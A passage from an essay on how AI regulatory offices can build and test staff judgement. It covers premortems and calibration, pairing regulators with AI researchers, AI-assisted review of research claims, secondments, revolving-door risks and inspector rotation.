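Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of the PreMortem Technique on Plan Confidence*, asked students to assess a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence more than methods such as listing pros and cons. The experiment didn't test whether they became more accurate. In the table, lowering the confident judge's 95% to 80% would improve that judge's Brier score from 0.2725 to 0.22, but lowering the cautious judge's 70% to 55% would worsen the score from 0.21 to 0.2325. An office should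 therefore measure people's calibration before trying to make them less confident.

### Pairing regulators with AI researchers

Two people often notice different things. When Shenoy and colleagues combined the findings of two auditors, the average score for identifying distortions rose from 21.9% to 33.9%, with half credit for partial answers. Three half-hour audits by different people also found more of the serious distortions than one person's 90-minute audit. Both calculations assume that somebody can tell which suggestions are correct, which is difficult.

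AI systems can help human reviewers find errors. In the same exercise, the best models probably identified more distortions than the human auditors did, although they couldn't run experiments. *DeepFact* (2026) reports that experts who checked research claims alone were right on only 60.8% of test items, despite high confidence. They improved when they reviewed an AI system's verdicts and reasons, and improved more with stronger systems. A transfer test should therefore measure people with and without the AI tools they would use at work.

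None of this shows that a regulator adds something an AI researcher lacks. To find out, an office should compare pairs made up of a regulator and an AI researcher with pairs of AI researchers, since a second person might help whatever their background. Each person should record an answer before the discussion, so that the office can see whether the regulator contributed a good question or merely deferred to the researcher.

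### Secondments and rotation

A regulator could learn more about AI by working at a developer for a year, or an AI researcher could spend a year at the regulatory agency. Von Knebel describes British programmes that bring private-sector experts into government, a Singaporean programme that moves people in both directions, and a Canadian plan to bring 50 outside leaders into the public service. These examples show that exchanges are practical, but they don't show whether exchanges improve judgement.

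Exchanges also risk making officials dependent on companies. Officials may come to see a company's staff as colleagues, or hope for a job there. Von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later joined industry became more supportive of it during their final year in office. But some studies found that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, so the hope of a job doesn't always make officials lenient.

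Von Knebel recommends that regulators wait at least two years before joining a company they oversaw, though he acknowledges that such rules can put off good recruits. He also wants secondments to have explicit goals for passing on knowledge, because an office that keeps borrowing experts without learning from them becomes more dependent on them. An office could send its own staff to a university or an independent testing body first, and to a developer only for knowledge they can't get elsewhere. Someone who has worked at a developer shouldn't return to lead the office's oversight of that developer.

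Rotation is the only one of these remedies with much evidence from regulators. The studies of device and restaurant inspectors support sending a different inspector, though the estimated drop in recalls comes from a model, not a trial. Rotating staff between AI companies would preserve more of their knowledge than moving them out of AI.

An office can also use the transfer test to check how a secondment has affected an official's judgement. The official would judge disguised cases before and after the secondment, including cases from the host company, cases from its competitors and similar cases from elsewhere. If the official gets better at finding faults in all of them, the secondment has probably been worthwhile. If the official improves on all but the host's cases, the office should suspect that the official has grown too trusting of the company.
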